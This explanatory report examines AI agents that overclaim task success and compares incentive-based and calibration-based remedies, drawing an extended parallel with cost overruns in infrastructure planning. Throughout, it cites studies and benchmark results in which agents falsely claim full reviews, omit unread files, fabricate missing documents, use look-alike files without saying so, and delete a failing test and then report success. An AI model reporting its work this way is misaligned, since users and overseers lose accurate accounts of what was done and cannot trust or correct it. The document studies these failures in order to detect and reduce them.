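# Incentive fixes and calibration fixes for AI agents that overclaim task success

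## What overclaiming is and the two kinds of remedy

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do a task, for instance by reading files, running commands or changing a database. It usually ends by writing a report. An *overclaim* is a report that asserts more work, success or ability than the evidence supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now hand agents long jobs and seldom follow each step, so the report often becomes the main account of what happened. Overseers can change what the agent gains from reporting success and catch the false reports, or they can train the agent to state its chances of success accurately and check the work themselves. The choice seems to depend on why the report was wrong.

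This report uses one invented example throughout. A company asks an agent to review 40 source files for security faults. The agent opens 31 of them, writes up four faults, and ends with "I have completed a full review of all 40 files."

At least three different agents could have produced that sentence. One tracks what earns approval. Its own record lists 31 files, it reports 40 because complete reviews score well, and it would report 31 if admitted gaps scored better. This is *strategic misreporting*. Another agent ran a command that listed all 40 file names, and its best estimate is that it covered them all. Asked for a probability, it would answer 97%. This is *sincere error*. The remaining possibility is a *learned habit*: training rewarded cheerful closing messages, and the agent now produces one whether it has opened 31 files or 12, and whatever anyone rewards today. "Strategic" and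 "sincere" describe how reports respond to reward and to evidence, and neither word assumes that an AI has intentions as a person does. (Students of public works draw a similar line between strategic misrepresentation and optimism bias when a cost forecast proves too low.)

### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives the task and a list of tools, and it outputs a *tool call*, such as a request to open a file. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then outputs the next call, and so on until it writes a final message instead. The full record of calls, results and messages is the *transcript*.

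An agent's transcript differs from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

In the 40-file case, the transcript holds text from 31 files and nothing from the other nine. That alone refutes the report, whatever the agent's motives or the quality of its review. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. In its file-review tests, which were much like the invented case, about two thirds of runs left at least one file untouched, although a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as touched. The paper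 also separates explicit false claims from omissions, in which the agent delivers its findings without mentioning the gap. An omission can mislead a reader just as badly, though it contains no false sentence.

### Progress, completion and capability

Agents overclaim about different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

A claim about *progress* describes the state of the task partway through. If the agent reports 30 files reviewed when it has opened 20, the transcript up to that point shows that the claim is false. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) applies this standard to staged tasks, counting a report as reliable when it names the stage that the environment's state implies at that moment. In its experiments, reports changed with the conditions for continuing even when actual progress stayed the same. Many of the failures were missing reports rather than wrong ones, so unreliable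 progress reporting includes more than overclaiming.

Claims about *completion* come at the end, and they mix statements about actions with statements about results. A reader can check "I read every file" against the transcript, but checking "the fault is fixed" requires looking at the outcome. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Laksh Advani calls a completion claim a "false success" when the state of the environment contradicts it. Agents often make such claims alongside real work. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, and the change request the user cared about was unchanged. In another session, the agent reported "All changes are in place" when the page's add and edit forms still lacked the new control. A user quoted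 in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files despite its report. The new function was there, but nothing called it.

A *capability* claim is about what the agent can do. Some are easy to check. If an agent offers to send an email but has no email tool, its list of tools shows that the claim is false. Others are forecasts, which can only be refuted over a series of comparable tasks. If an agent gives itself a 90% chance of finding the faults and then misses them, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because it allowed for one failure in ten. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on such a series, and some that predicted a 77% success rate succeeded 22% of the time.

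### How a grader comes to reward a false report

Developers train agents partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a *grader* scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another language model. It often gives one score to the whole attempt, so training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including the closing sentence.

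Suppose the agent attempts the 40-file review eight times and opens about 31 files each time. It claims a full review in three attempts and admits that it missed some files in the other five. The grader sees only the final reports, and gives 0.9 to the ones that look complete and 0.6 to the ones that admit a shortfall. The average is about 0.71. A common family of algorithms compares each attempt with the average of its group, so training makes the false claim more likely and the admission less likely. The number of files opened does not enter the calculation, so an agent that did open all 40 would also score 0.9, the same as one that falsely claimed to.

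These scores are invented, but appearances do mislead real graders. Advani found that language models acting as judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Yang and colleagues cite a case from a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict what tools would return learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from the judge without improving its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it had not, and explains that training can teach this behaviour because attempts that a grader wrongly accepts earn a high reward.

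Smyth and colleagues add that on an easy task, doing the work and reporting it done go together. As the task gets longer or more tedious, finishing it takes more effort, but claiming to have finished takes no more than before. They did not test whether this difference in effort caused the overclaims they measured.

### The two families of remedy

In the *incentive fix*, developers stop rewarding false reports, reward admissions of failure, and add *detection*, which means comparing a report with what the agent did or had evidence of. Much of the fix depends on detection, because a grader who cannot tell a false report from a true one cannot withhold the reward. Developers can avoid this problem by building tasks in which the truth is known in advance. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model coding jobs with an obstacle that made them impossible, tools that returned only errors, and questions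 about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete the task.

The *calibration fix* corrects the agent's estimate of its own success. An agent is *calibrated* if the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Developers can train for this or adjust the stated numbers afterwards. An overseer deciding which jobs to inspect also needs the agent to have *discrimination*, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and says "35%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the overseer choose. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

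To train calibration, developers use a *proper scoring rule*, a reward that is highest on average when the agent states its true estimate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, which deducts the squared distance between the stated probability *q* and the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the real chance of success is 0.6, an agent that says 0.6 loses 0.24 on average:

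0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Reporting 0.9 raises the average loss to 0.33, so the agent no longer gains by exaggerating. The other half of the calibration fix is *independent verification*, which means checking the result without relying on the agent's account.

Verification, which checks whether the code still contains faults, is easy to confuse with detection, which checks whether an agent that claimed to have opened 40 files did so. An agent that opens every file, misses a serious fault and reports a full review will pass detection but fail verification.

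Incentive fixes and calibration fixes also overlap because a scoring rule is itself a reward. The rule needs accurate records of whether tasks succeeded. If those records come from the same grader that accepted the false report, the agent will learn to predict the grader's approval, and its confidence will be well calibrated to the chance of approval rather than the chance of success.

### Why the diagnosis seems to decide

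The grader described earlier gives 0.9 for an apparently complete review and 0.6 for an admitted gap. Suppose an auditor also checks every report and deducts one point for a false claim of completeness. An agent that has a list of the files it didn't open, and responds to reward, now expects −0.1 from the false claim and 0.6 from the admission, so it admits the gap. The sincere agent, which puts the chance of a gap at 3%, expects 0.87 from claiming completeness, so it keeps doing so. The auditor would have to deduct ten points to make the two options equal for this agent, and even then the agent would have no better idea of which files it had missed.

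A calibration fix can also fail on its own. Training may give an agent an excellent estimate of its own coverage, but if approval still depends on reporting 40 files, a strategic agent will report 40. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes agents that claim to have finished a large task but, when he asks whether they completed the full instructions, immediately say they did not. Better self-knowledge would add little in such cases.

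The argument is slightly too simple, because it assumes the agent considers the penalty in advance. A penalty applied during training changes the model's parameters however likely the agent thought success was. It may helpfully teach a sincere agent to open more files, but it may instead teach it to hedge every claim. Agents that overclaim out of habit fit the scheme worst, since they may have the evidence and still not consult it. Announcing a new penalty after training may not change their closing message at all.

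### What caused the behaviour and what drives it now

A bad reward can make an agent overconfident without making it chase reward, so false reports caused by a bad reward don't prove that the agent is chasing reward.

The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues observe that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same reward as a mistake. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training favours guessing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their explanation is that, unless something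 in training preserves variety, the model can maximise its score by putting all its probability on a single correct answer to each training problem. On a slightly different problem that answer may be wrong, but the model's confidence stays near 1. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent a grader or to have evidence that it is wrong.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its actions. A model can earn high reward without doing either. In one example the paper cites, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned instead to run to the right, where the coin had always been. But reward-seeking in the paper's sense does occur. A late version of o3, from a training run without safety training,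 broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time after absorbing documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after absorbing documents describing one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the mechanism behind a behaviour can shift during training.

The model may have learned to overclaim without any bad reward. One explanation from Smyth and colleagues is that its training tasks were so easy that it always did the work it reported. Graders then never rewarded a false report, but nothing in training distinguished "finish the task" from "announce that the task is finished", and the model may have learned to announce completion. In that case, an overseer would have no bad reward to remove.

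The present mechanism matters because it determines how the agent behaves when conditions change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects among possible motivations, argues that motives that produce identical behaviour in training can produce very different behaviour in deployment. If the 40-file agent moves to a company that openly values admitting gaps, the strategic agent starts to report 31. The sincere agent changes its report only when someone shows it the list of unopened files, and the habitual agent may not change at all.

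Observing more reports will not separate these cases. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated houses with only a first-person camera view and no signal of whether their actions had worked, and required each to end with a report. For the ten models they analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. Chen and colleagues concede that behaviour in their test cannot show whether the models misjudged the state of the task or used the report as a default way to exit. Greenblatt is similarly tentative about the agents that confessed when asked. He suspects a mix of learned heuristics and motivated reasoning, reinforced by poor grading on hard-to-check tasks, more than a deliberate plan to deceive.

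## What infrastructure planning learned from the same choice

Governments faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Before a government approves a railway or road, planners forecast its cost and use, and these forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) reports that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Railways also attracted about half the passengers forecast. These forecasts resemble an agent's claims about its capabilities more than its claims to have completed a task, because nobody can refute them when they are made.

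### Optimism or misrepresentation

Poor data and crude models don't explain the pattern well. Flyvbjerg points out that honest technical mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improve. But most of the errors ran in one direction, and cost forecasts did not improve over the 70 years his data covered.

That left two explanations. *Optimism bias* is a tendency to judge future events more favourably than experience warrants, so an optimistic planner believes the low cost estimate. *Strategic misrepresentation* is deliberately understating costs and overstating benefits to win funding over competing projects. In an AI agent, optimism bias corresponds to sincere error, and strategic misrepresentation corresponds to strategic misreporting.

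Flyvbjerg proposed that optimism explains most of the error when planners face little political or organisational pressure, and that misrepresentation explains more as pressure rises, for instance when cities compete for a national rail budget. The proposal is schematic and has no measured scale of pressure behind it. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) applies the idea to big projects that top management watches closely, predicting that any bias in them is likely to come mainly from politics, though cognitive bias is probably present too.

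The cost figures alone can't test this, because both explanations predict that costs will be underestimated. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) tries to separate them by arguing that optimism alone should have faded over the decades as forecasters learned from their mistakes. This is not a strong argument, because the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, on whose work Flyvbjerg builds, found that such errors persist even in people who know about them.

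Interviews provide better evidence. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) recounts a case from the American researcher Martin Wachs. A planner told Wachs about repeatedly raising passenger figures and lowering cost figures to satisfy a local official who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people, the official blamed the staff's forecasts. Another planner told Flyvbjerg's team, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. These planners had evidence against their own forecasts, like an agent whose record lists 31 files. The interviews show that some planners misrepresent costs, but not how many.

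### A remedy for each cause

In a 2003 article, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo attributed bad business forecasts mainly to optimism. Flyvbjerg (2003) objected, in a comment titled *Delusions of Success*, that both the causes and the cures are different when organisational pressure leads people to "cook" their forecasts.

A planner who wants to be accurate will welcome a better forecasting method, but a city manager competing for a rail grant has no use for one, because a city that is alone in reporting honest costs will lose the money to the others. To get honest forecasts from that manager, a government has to change the incentives. Flyvbjerg recommends that promoters carry the financial risk of their own forecasts, that independent auditors review those forecasts, and that governments halt projects whose benefits look inflated. He would consider professional and even criminal penalties for people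 who consistently mislead.

The remedies can't be fully separated, because an auditor also needs a good forecasting method to check the planner's figure against. Optimism and misrepresentation can also occur in the same project, so Flyvbjerg wants better methods combined with accountability.

A little evidence suggests that sharing financial risk reduces cost overruns. Jung Eun Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, cites the consultancy Mott MacDonald's review of 50 large British public projects. Costs overran by 47% on average where the government bought the project in the traditional way, and by 1% where private investors took on part of the risk. But only 11 projects had private investors, and Mott MacDonald attributed part of the difference to the more careful business cases that these deals required.

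### Reference class forecasting

The main remedy for optimism is *reference class forecasting*, which predicts how a project will turn out from the results of similar past projects. Kahneman liked to explain it with a story about a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken, the team's expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and took another eight years. The expert had known these figures when the team made its first estimate but had not used them.

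Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi turned the idea into a procedure for the UK's Department for Transport. For a new motorway that planners expect to cost £100 million, it works as follows:

1. *Choose comparable past projects.* The class must be large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new project. For roads, they used 172 completed projects.
2. *Take the distribution of outcomes.* Of those roads, 40% overran their budgets by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.
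3. *Place the new project in the distribution.* If the government will accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget, it adds 32% and sets aside £132 million. If it will accept an even chance, it adds 15% and sets aside £115 million.

Advocates of the method say that it bypasses both causes because it does not ask planners how they expect construction to go, so neither their hopes nor their motives can bias the estimate. For Edinburgh's planned second tram line, for example, the promoters started from a cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, which made about £320 million. Consultants reviewing the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament instead added the standard 57% for rail and got £400 million, without having to decide whether the promoters were optimistic or dishonest.

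A motivated planner can still lower the estimate, for example through the choice of class. The British categories group guided buses on wheels with roads and those on tracks with rail. At the one-in-five level of risk, a £100 million guided-bus scheme needs a budget of £132 million if it counts as a road and £157 million if it counts as rail, so a promoter short of money has reason to argue that it is a road. The rules also permit a smaller addition if planners can show that they estimate better than their colleagues did on past projects, and a promoter will look hard for such evidence.

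Promoters can also offset the uplift by lowering their original estimate. A promoter who wants the final budget to stay at £100 million can submit £76 million and let the 32% uplift raise it. Park reports a similar worry, that planners will become more optimistic once they know someone will adjust their figures.

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg differ on how much this matters. Kahneman told Park that the method also reduces deliberate bias if independent agencies do the checking. Flyvbjerg thinks its potential is low where misrepresentation is the main problem, because the planners don't want accuracy. Their positions are closer than they look, because Flyvbjerg is worried about planners who decide for themselves whether to use the method, and Kahneman's condition takes that decision away from them.

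### The British results

The UK made reference class forecasting mandatory for large public projects in 2003, and Park compared cost overruns before and after the change. The 50 earlier projects in Mott MacDonald's review overran by 38% on average. Park collected 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. These overran by 5% on average, though individual projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

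The fall is impressive, but the two groups are not very alike. Mott MacDonald's review covered large public procurement in general, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, which had overrun by only about 20% in Flyvbjerg's international data. If planners estimate £100 million for a road that ends up costing £120 million, it is 20% over the estimate but only about 4% over a budget of £115 million. Park's British roads overran by a similar 4.7%. Larger budgets might therefore account for most of the improvement, with planners as optimistic or as strategic as before. The government would still benefit from knowing roughly what it was committing to, but it might pay more in the end because, as Flyvbjerg concedes, contractors tend to spend reserves they know about.

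Park also looked at 68 large American transport projects to check whether forecasting had improved everywhere. Planners meant British budgets to have a 50% chance of being sufficient, and 62% of projects stayed within them, while American planners aimed for 70% and only 53% of projects stayed within budget. This comparison is probably the study's best evidence. The average overruns were much closer, at 5.3% in Britain and 7.7% in the United States, so low overruns were possible without reference class forecasting. Park found a statistically significant difference after recalculating the British budgets as if planners had aimed for 70%, but the difference among roads alone did not meet the study's threshold for significance. The data also exclude cancelled projects and cost increases before the design was complete, when much of the increase happens.

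The British reforms changed incentives as well as forecasting. Andrew Forster (2018) reports in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that the government also made local authorities carry more of the risk of overruns on their own transport projects. Park's comparison does not separate the effect of this incentive fix from that of the forecasting method, so the reforms can't show, as Park concludes, that a fix for honest mistakes also works against deliberate ones.

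### Whether bias explains the overruns at all

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject the whole diagnosis and call "error or lie" a false dichotomy. They argue that costs rise mostly because projects are complex and change between the first plan and completion. They accept that optimism and deception influence some early cost targets, but say no one has shown that these are the main cause.

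They also argue that Flyvbjerg's original data, which covered 258 projects in 20 countries between 1910 and 1998, is unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg measured overruns from the budget when the decision to build was made. They prefer to measure from the budget when contracts are signed, which usually gives a smaller overrun. They cite an Australian study in which 66% of projects came in on or under budget.

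Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that plans change but deny that this is the root cause of overruns, because planners know from experience to expect changes and still leave too little room for them. They argue that innocent mistakes would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, but 86% of the projects overran. Peter Love's own earlier work found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian projects. Flyvbjerg's team defends measuring overruns from the decision to build, because they want to know whether governments had accurate figures when they committed to a project. They add that the Australian study lacked early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of those had overrun early on. They also deny treating delusion and deception as alternatives, since both can affect the same project.

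Their reply is convincing on the data and the starting point but less so on the root cause, because errors can run in one direction even when no planner is biased. Suppose ten cities make honest cost estimates, some too high and some too low, and the government funds the project with the lowest estimate. The winner will probably be a city that guessed too low. If the government does this every year, most funded projects will overrun even though nobody was optimistic or dishonest. A grader that scores only an agent's closing reports selects overclaims in much the same way.

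Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the cost and duration of one's own plans, rests on methodological artifacts. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, replied that their critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered.

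### What an overseer of AI agents can do differently

The dispute has lasted partly because nobody can plan the same railway twice, once with cities competing for funds and once without. An overseer of AI agents can run the equivalent experiment by repeating the 40-file review a hundred times and changing only the description of the grader. Researchers persuaded planners to talk in order to learn what they had privately known, whereas an agent's transcript lists the files it opened, though it may not show why the agent reported more. A developer can also retrain the agent, while a government can mostly change only the rules its planners work under.

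Agents also build up a track record quickly. Britain's class of 172 roads represents decades of construction, but an agent might finish as many file reviews within days. If an overseer checks 200 claims of a full review and finds that 60 were true, the next such claim deserves about 30% confidence, whatever the agent says about itself. (Statistical correction of an agent's stated confidence is a refinement of this idea.)

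A road built in 1990 is still comparable to a new one, but an AI model's record may no longer apply once its developer replaces the model. The new model was trained differently and may overclaim more, less or about different things. The overseer then has to choose between the old model's long record and a handful of runs from the new one. A team eager to deploy the new model may, like the promoter of the guided bus, be tempted to pick whichever record looks better.

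## Establishing that an agent's reports are inflated

Before choosing a remedy, an overseer needs to know whether the agent's reports are inflated and by how much. The overseer can find this out by comparing each report with the transcript, without judging the agent's motives.

### Comparing a report with its transcript

Suppose the report on the 40-file review also says that the project's tests pass. The comparison has three steps:

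1. *List the claims.* This report makes two that the overseer can check: the agent reviewed 40 files, and the tests pass. A remark such as "the code is in good shape" is too vague to check.
2. *Find the record that each claim requires.* For a file review, the text of the file must appear in a tool result. For passing tests, the transcript must contain a successful test run after the last change to the code.
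3. *Classify each gap.* Nine files are missing. If the report mentions them, the agent has admitted the gap. If it lists four faults and leaves coverage out, the agent has omitted the gap. By writing "all 40 files", the agent falsely denies it.

The second step needs the most care, because a genuine result may be for something other than what the agent is reporting on. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent uploaded a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run.

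The overseer also needs a rule for claims that the transcript neither supports nor contradicts. *AgentSWE* counts a report as unsupported only if the transcript contradicts it. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the transcript shows. For example, one agent reduced a code checker's output to a line with the number of files checked, 236, and then reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no problems. When the evidence is missing, Yang and colleagues mark the claim as unresolved. They also accept ordinary inferences, so an agent may report that an installation created its usual file without checking that the file exists. A stricter rule yields more overclaims from the same transcripts, so an overclaiming rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which rule was used.

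In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Careless reporting would presumably produce some reports that are too modest, so these errors look like inflation, although the numbers are small.

This procedure covers claims about actions. Claims about results, such as the false successes Advani studied, and forecasts of success need other evidence.

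### OverclaimBench

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks much like the 40-file case. The agent has to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a company's computing infrastructure (100 files), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), check 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from 519 documents.

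The researchers planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. They recorded in advance every line an agent would have to read to identify each defect. They also checked that each task's files would fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model, so lack of room does not explain why those models left files unread. In the instructions, they did not pressure the agent to lie, and they asked it to say how it had scoped its review.

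Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

A program then searched each transcript and counted a file as touched only if a tool result contained at least one line unique to that file, so seeing the file's name was not enough. For runs with untouched files, a language model judge classified the gap using the agent's final message, its saved report and the coverage list.

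Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Of these runs, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the untouched files.

| Verdict | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
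| Gap omitted | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Full review falsely claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Some false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports misled more subtly, by omission. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not say that it had opened only 136 of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported honestly that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

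Counting only false claims would rank the models incorrectly. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but it omitted the gap in another 65.9%. Its reports were therefore misleading more often than those of Claude Opus 5, which made false claims in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and never simply omitted a gap. The judge was also least reliable at distinguishing omissions from false claims. When Smyth and colleagues had it classify every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or only omitted the gap. The combined figure of 80.4% is therefore more reliable than the 52.8%.

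The rule for counting a file as touched is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In one published example, GPT-5.6-sol reported having read all 240 proofs when only 57% of the lines had appeared in its tool results, and the run still counted as complete. A stricter rule would reclassify some of the complete reviews as false claims.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Those that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because admissions were most common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. The amount of reading explains much of this. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. So a false claim probably doesn't make the review itself any worse, but it harms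 the user by giving no warning to check the rest.

### Requiring subagents

Dividing the work is one way to get more files read. Some agents can start *subagents*, which each do part of the job and report back. Smyth and colleagues carried out another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each half.

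Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% to about 31% of all runs, but rose from 80.7% to 93.8% as a share of incomplete runs. An incomplete review was therefore less likely to come with a warning, even though users would have received fewer misleading reports overall.

Smyth and colleagues emphasise the second result and conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that subagents made reporting worse. The reviews left incomplete with subagents may have differed in kind from those left incomplete without them. Admissions fell from 66 to 12, perhaps because subagents mostly closed the gaps that agents would otherwise have admitted.

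Smyth and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used only five scenarios and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They made the collections large and spread the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates describe demanding reviews, not agents' work in general. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. If they overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates are higher. Outsiders cannot freely repeat the experiment because the researchers share the files only with vetted researchers, to keep the defects out of future training data.

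### Blocking the task on purpose

The OverclaimBench tasks were long but possible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The title borrows from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Under the paper's formal definition, which does not mention intent, "upward deception" occurs when the final report indicates success but the agent's actual steps do not.

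They obstructed the tasks in five ways:

- The tool for reading the file was broken.
- The file opened but lacked the information the task needed.
- The file was unreadable, and a readable file with a similar name lay beside it.
- The agent had to download a document but had no tool for downloading.
- The document did not exist online.

With the broken reading tool, the models didn't report the failure in 62.5% of tasks on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. With the similarly named file, they used its contents without saying so in 53.6% of tasks. When the document did not exist, they wrote and saved one without indicating that it was invented in 45% of tasks.

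Inflated reports are easier to measure when the researcher blocks the agent from completing the task as asked. The researcher then knows before the run begins that an honest report must admit a failure or disclose a substitute, and does not have to work out from the transcript what the agent left out. Every run is also usable, because the agent always has a shortfall to report. Blocking the task also brings out fabrication, which a test of feasible work might seldom reveal.

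The method also distorts the results. Tools do not break on every real task, so the rates measure how agents report failures but not how often an overseer will receive false reports. Many of the reading tasks also required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, a DeepSeek model's unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. In the conference version, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0% with the broken reading tool, but only from 90.0% to 67.5% when the file lacked the information. Companies also impose fixed formats, so this part of the problem is realistic, but it comes partly from the instructions and an overseer can easily remove it.

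Instructions to report problems and not to guess also helped, reducing the combined rate of unreported failures and silent substitutions from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2.

Testers also can't use a blocked task to learn whether an agent stops early on work it could have finished. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to admit failure on impossible tasks, reported the problem every time the document did not exist, but did not report the failure in 72.5% of the tasks where it had no download tool. The later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. An overseer who tests only with broken tools and missing files may therefore approve an agent that still overclaims on long, feasible tasks.

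### Real coding sessions

In all these tests, researchers chose the tasks. Zhang (2026), working for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. More than half came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to have logged, and the rest came from Transluce's staff.

A language model judged whether the agent had *oversold* its success, meaning it had made its work seem more complete or better checked than the transcript supported. In one session, an agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then announced that it had converted the tests. Zhang called a case severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent, or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going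 live. A second model then argued against each severe verdict, and Zhang's team used the disagreements to refine the criteria.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own, or about 1% of the two combined. The headline figure of about 2% describes only the public sessions. Its charts show overselling of any degree in 34.7% of the public sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's. Nobody has established why the two groups differ so much, since the users, tasks and models all differed. Individual models' rates in the public sessions ranged from 17.4% to 62.2%, but for the same reason the study warns against comparing them.

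The severe figure is probably an underestimate. The judge had to find proof in the transcript without seeing the full code, and omissions were hard to catch. Its instructions also excluded cases in which the agent seemed to believe what it said. That exclusion is sensible for finding the worst incidents, but it makes the count depend on a guess about why the agent overclaimed. An overseer who wants to measure inflation before explaining it should start from the broader figure.

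Yang and colleagues drew on the same public collection and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of 435 reports. This is close to Zhang's 34.7%, but the two measure different things. Zhang's judge assessed whole sessions and counted a misleading claim even if the agent later corrected it, while Yang and colleagues took one report from each session and did not count unresolved claims as unfaithful. Both studies depend on logs volunteered by developers who work in public, and these developers' agents may be doing different work from agents used inside companies.

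### Choosing the denominator

The rates in these studies range from under 2% to over 80%. Much of the difference comes from using different denominators.

Suppose the agent from the 40-file example carries out 1,000 such reviews. It leaves files unopened in 100 of them and hides the gap in 80. It misses a serious fault in 200 reviews, including 50 of the 80 with a hidden gap. In two of those 50, the company relies on the false report and puts dangerous code into live use. The same agent then has four different rates:

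| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports per incomplete review | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Misleading reports per failure to find a fault | 50 ÷ 200 | 25% |
| Misleading reports per session | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8% |
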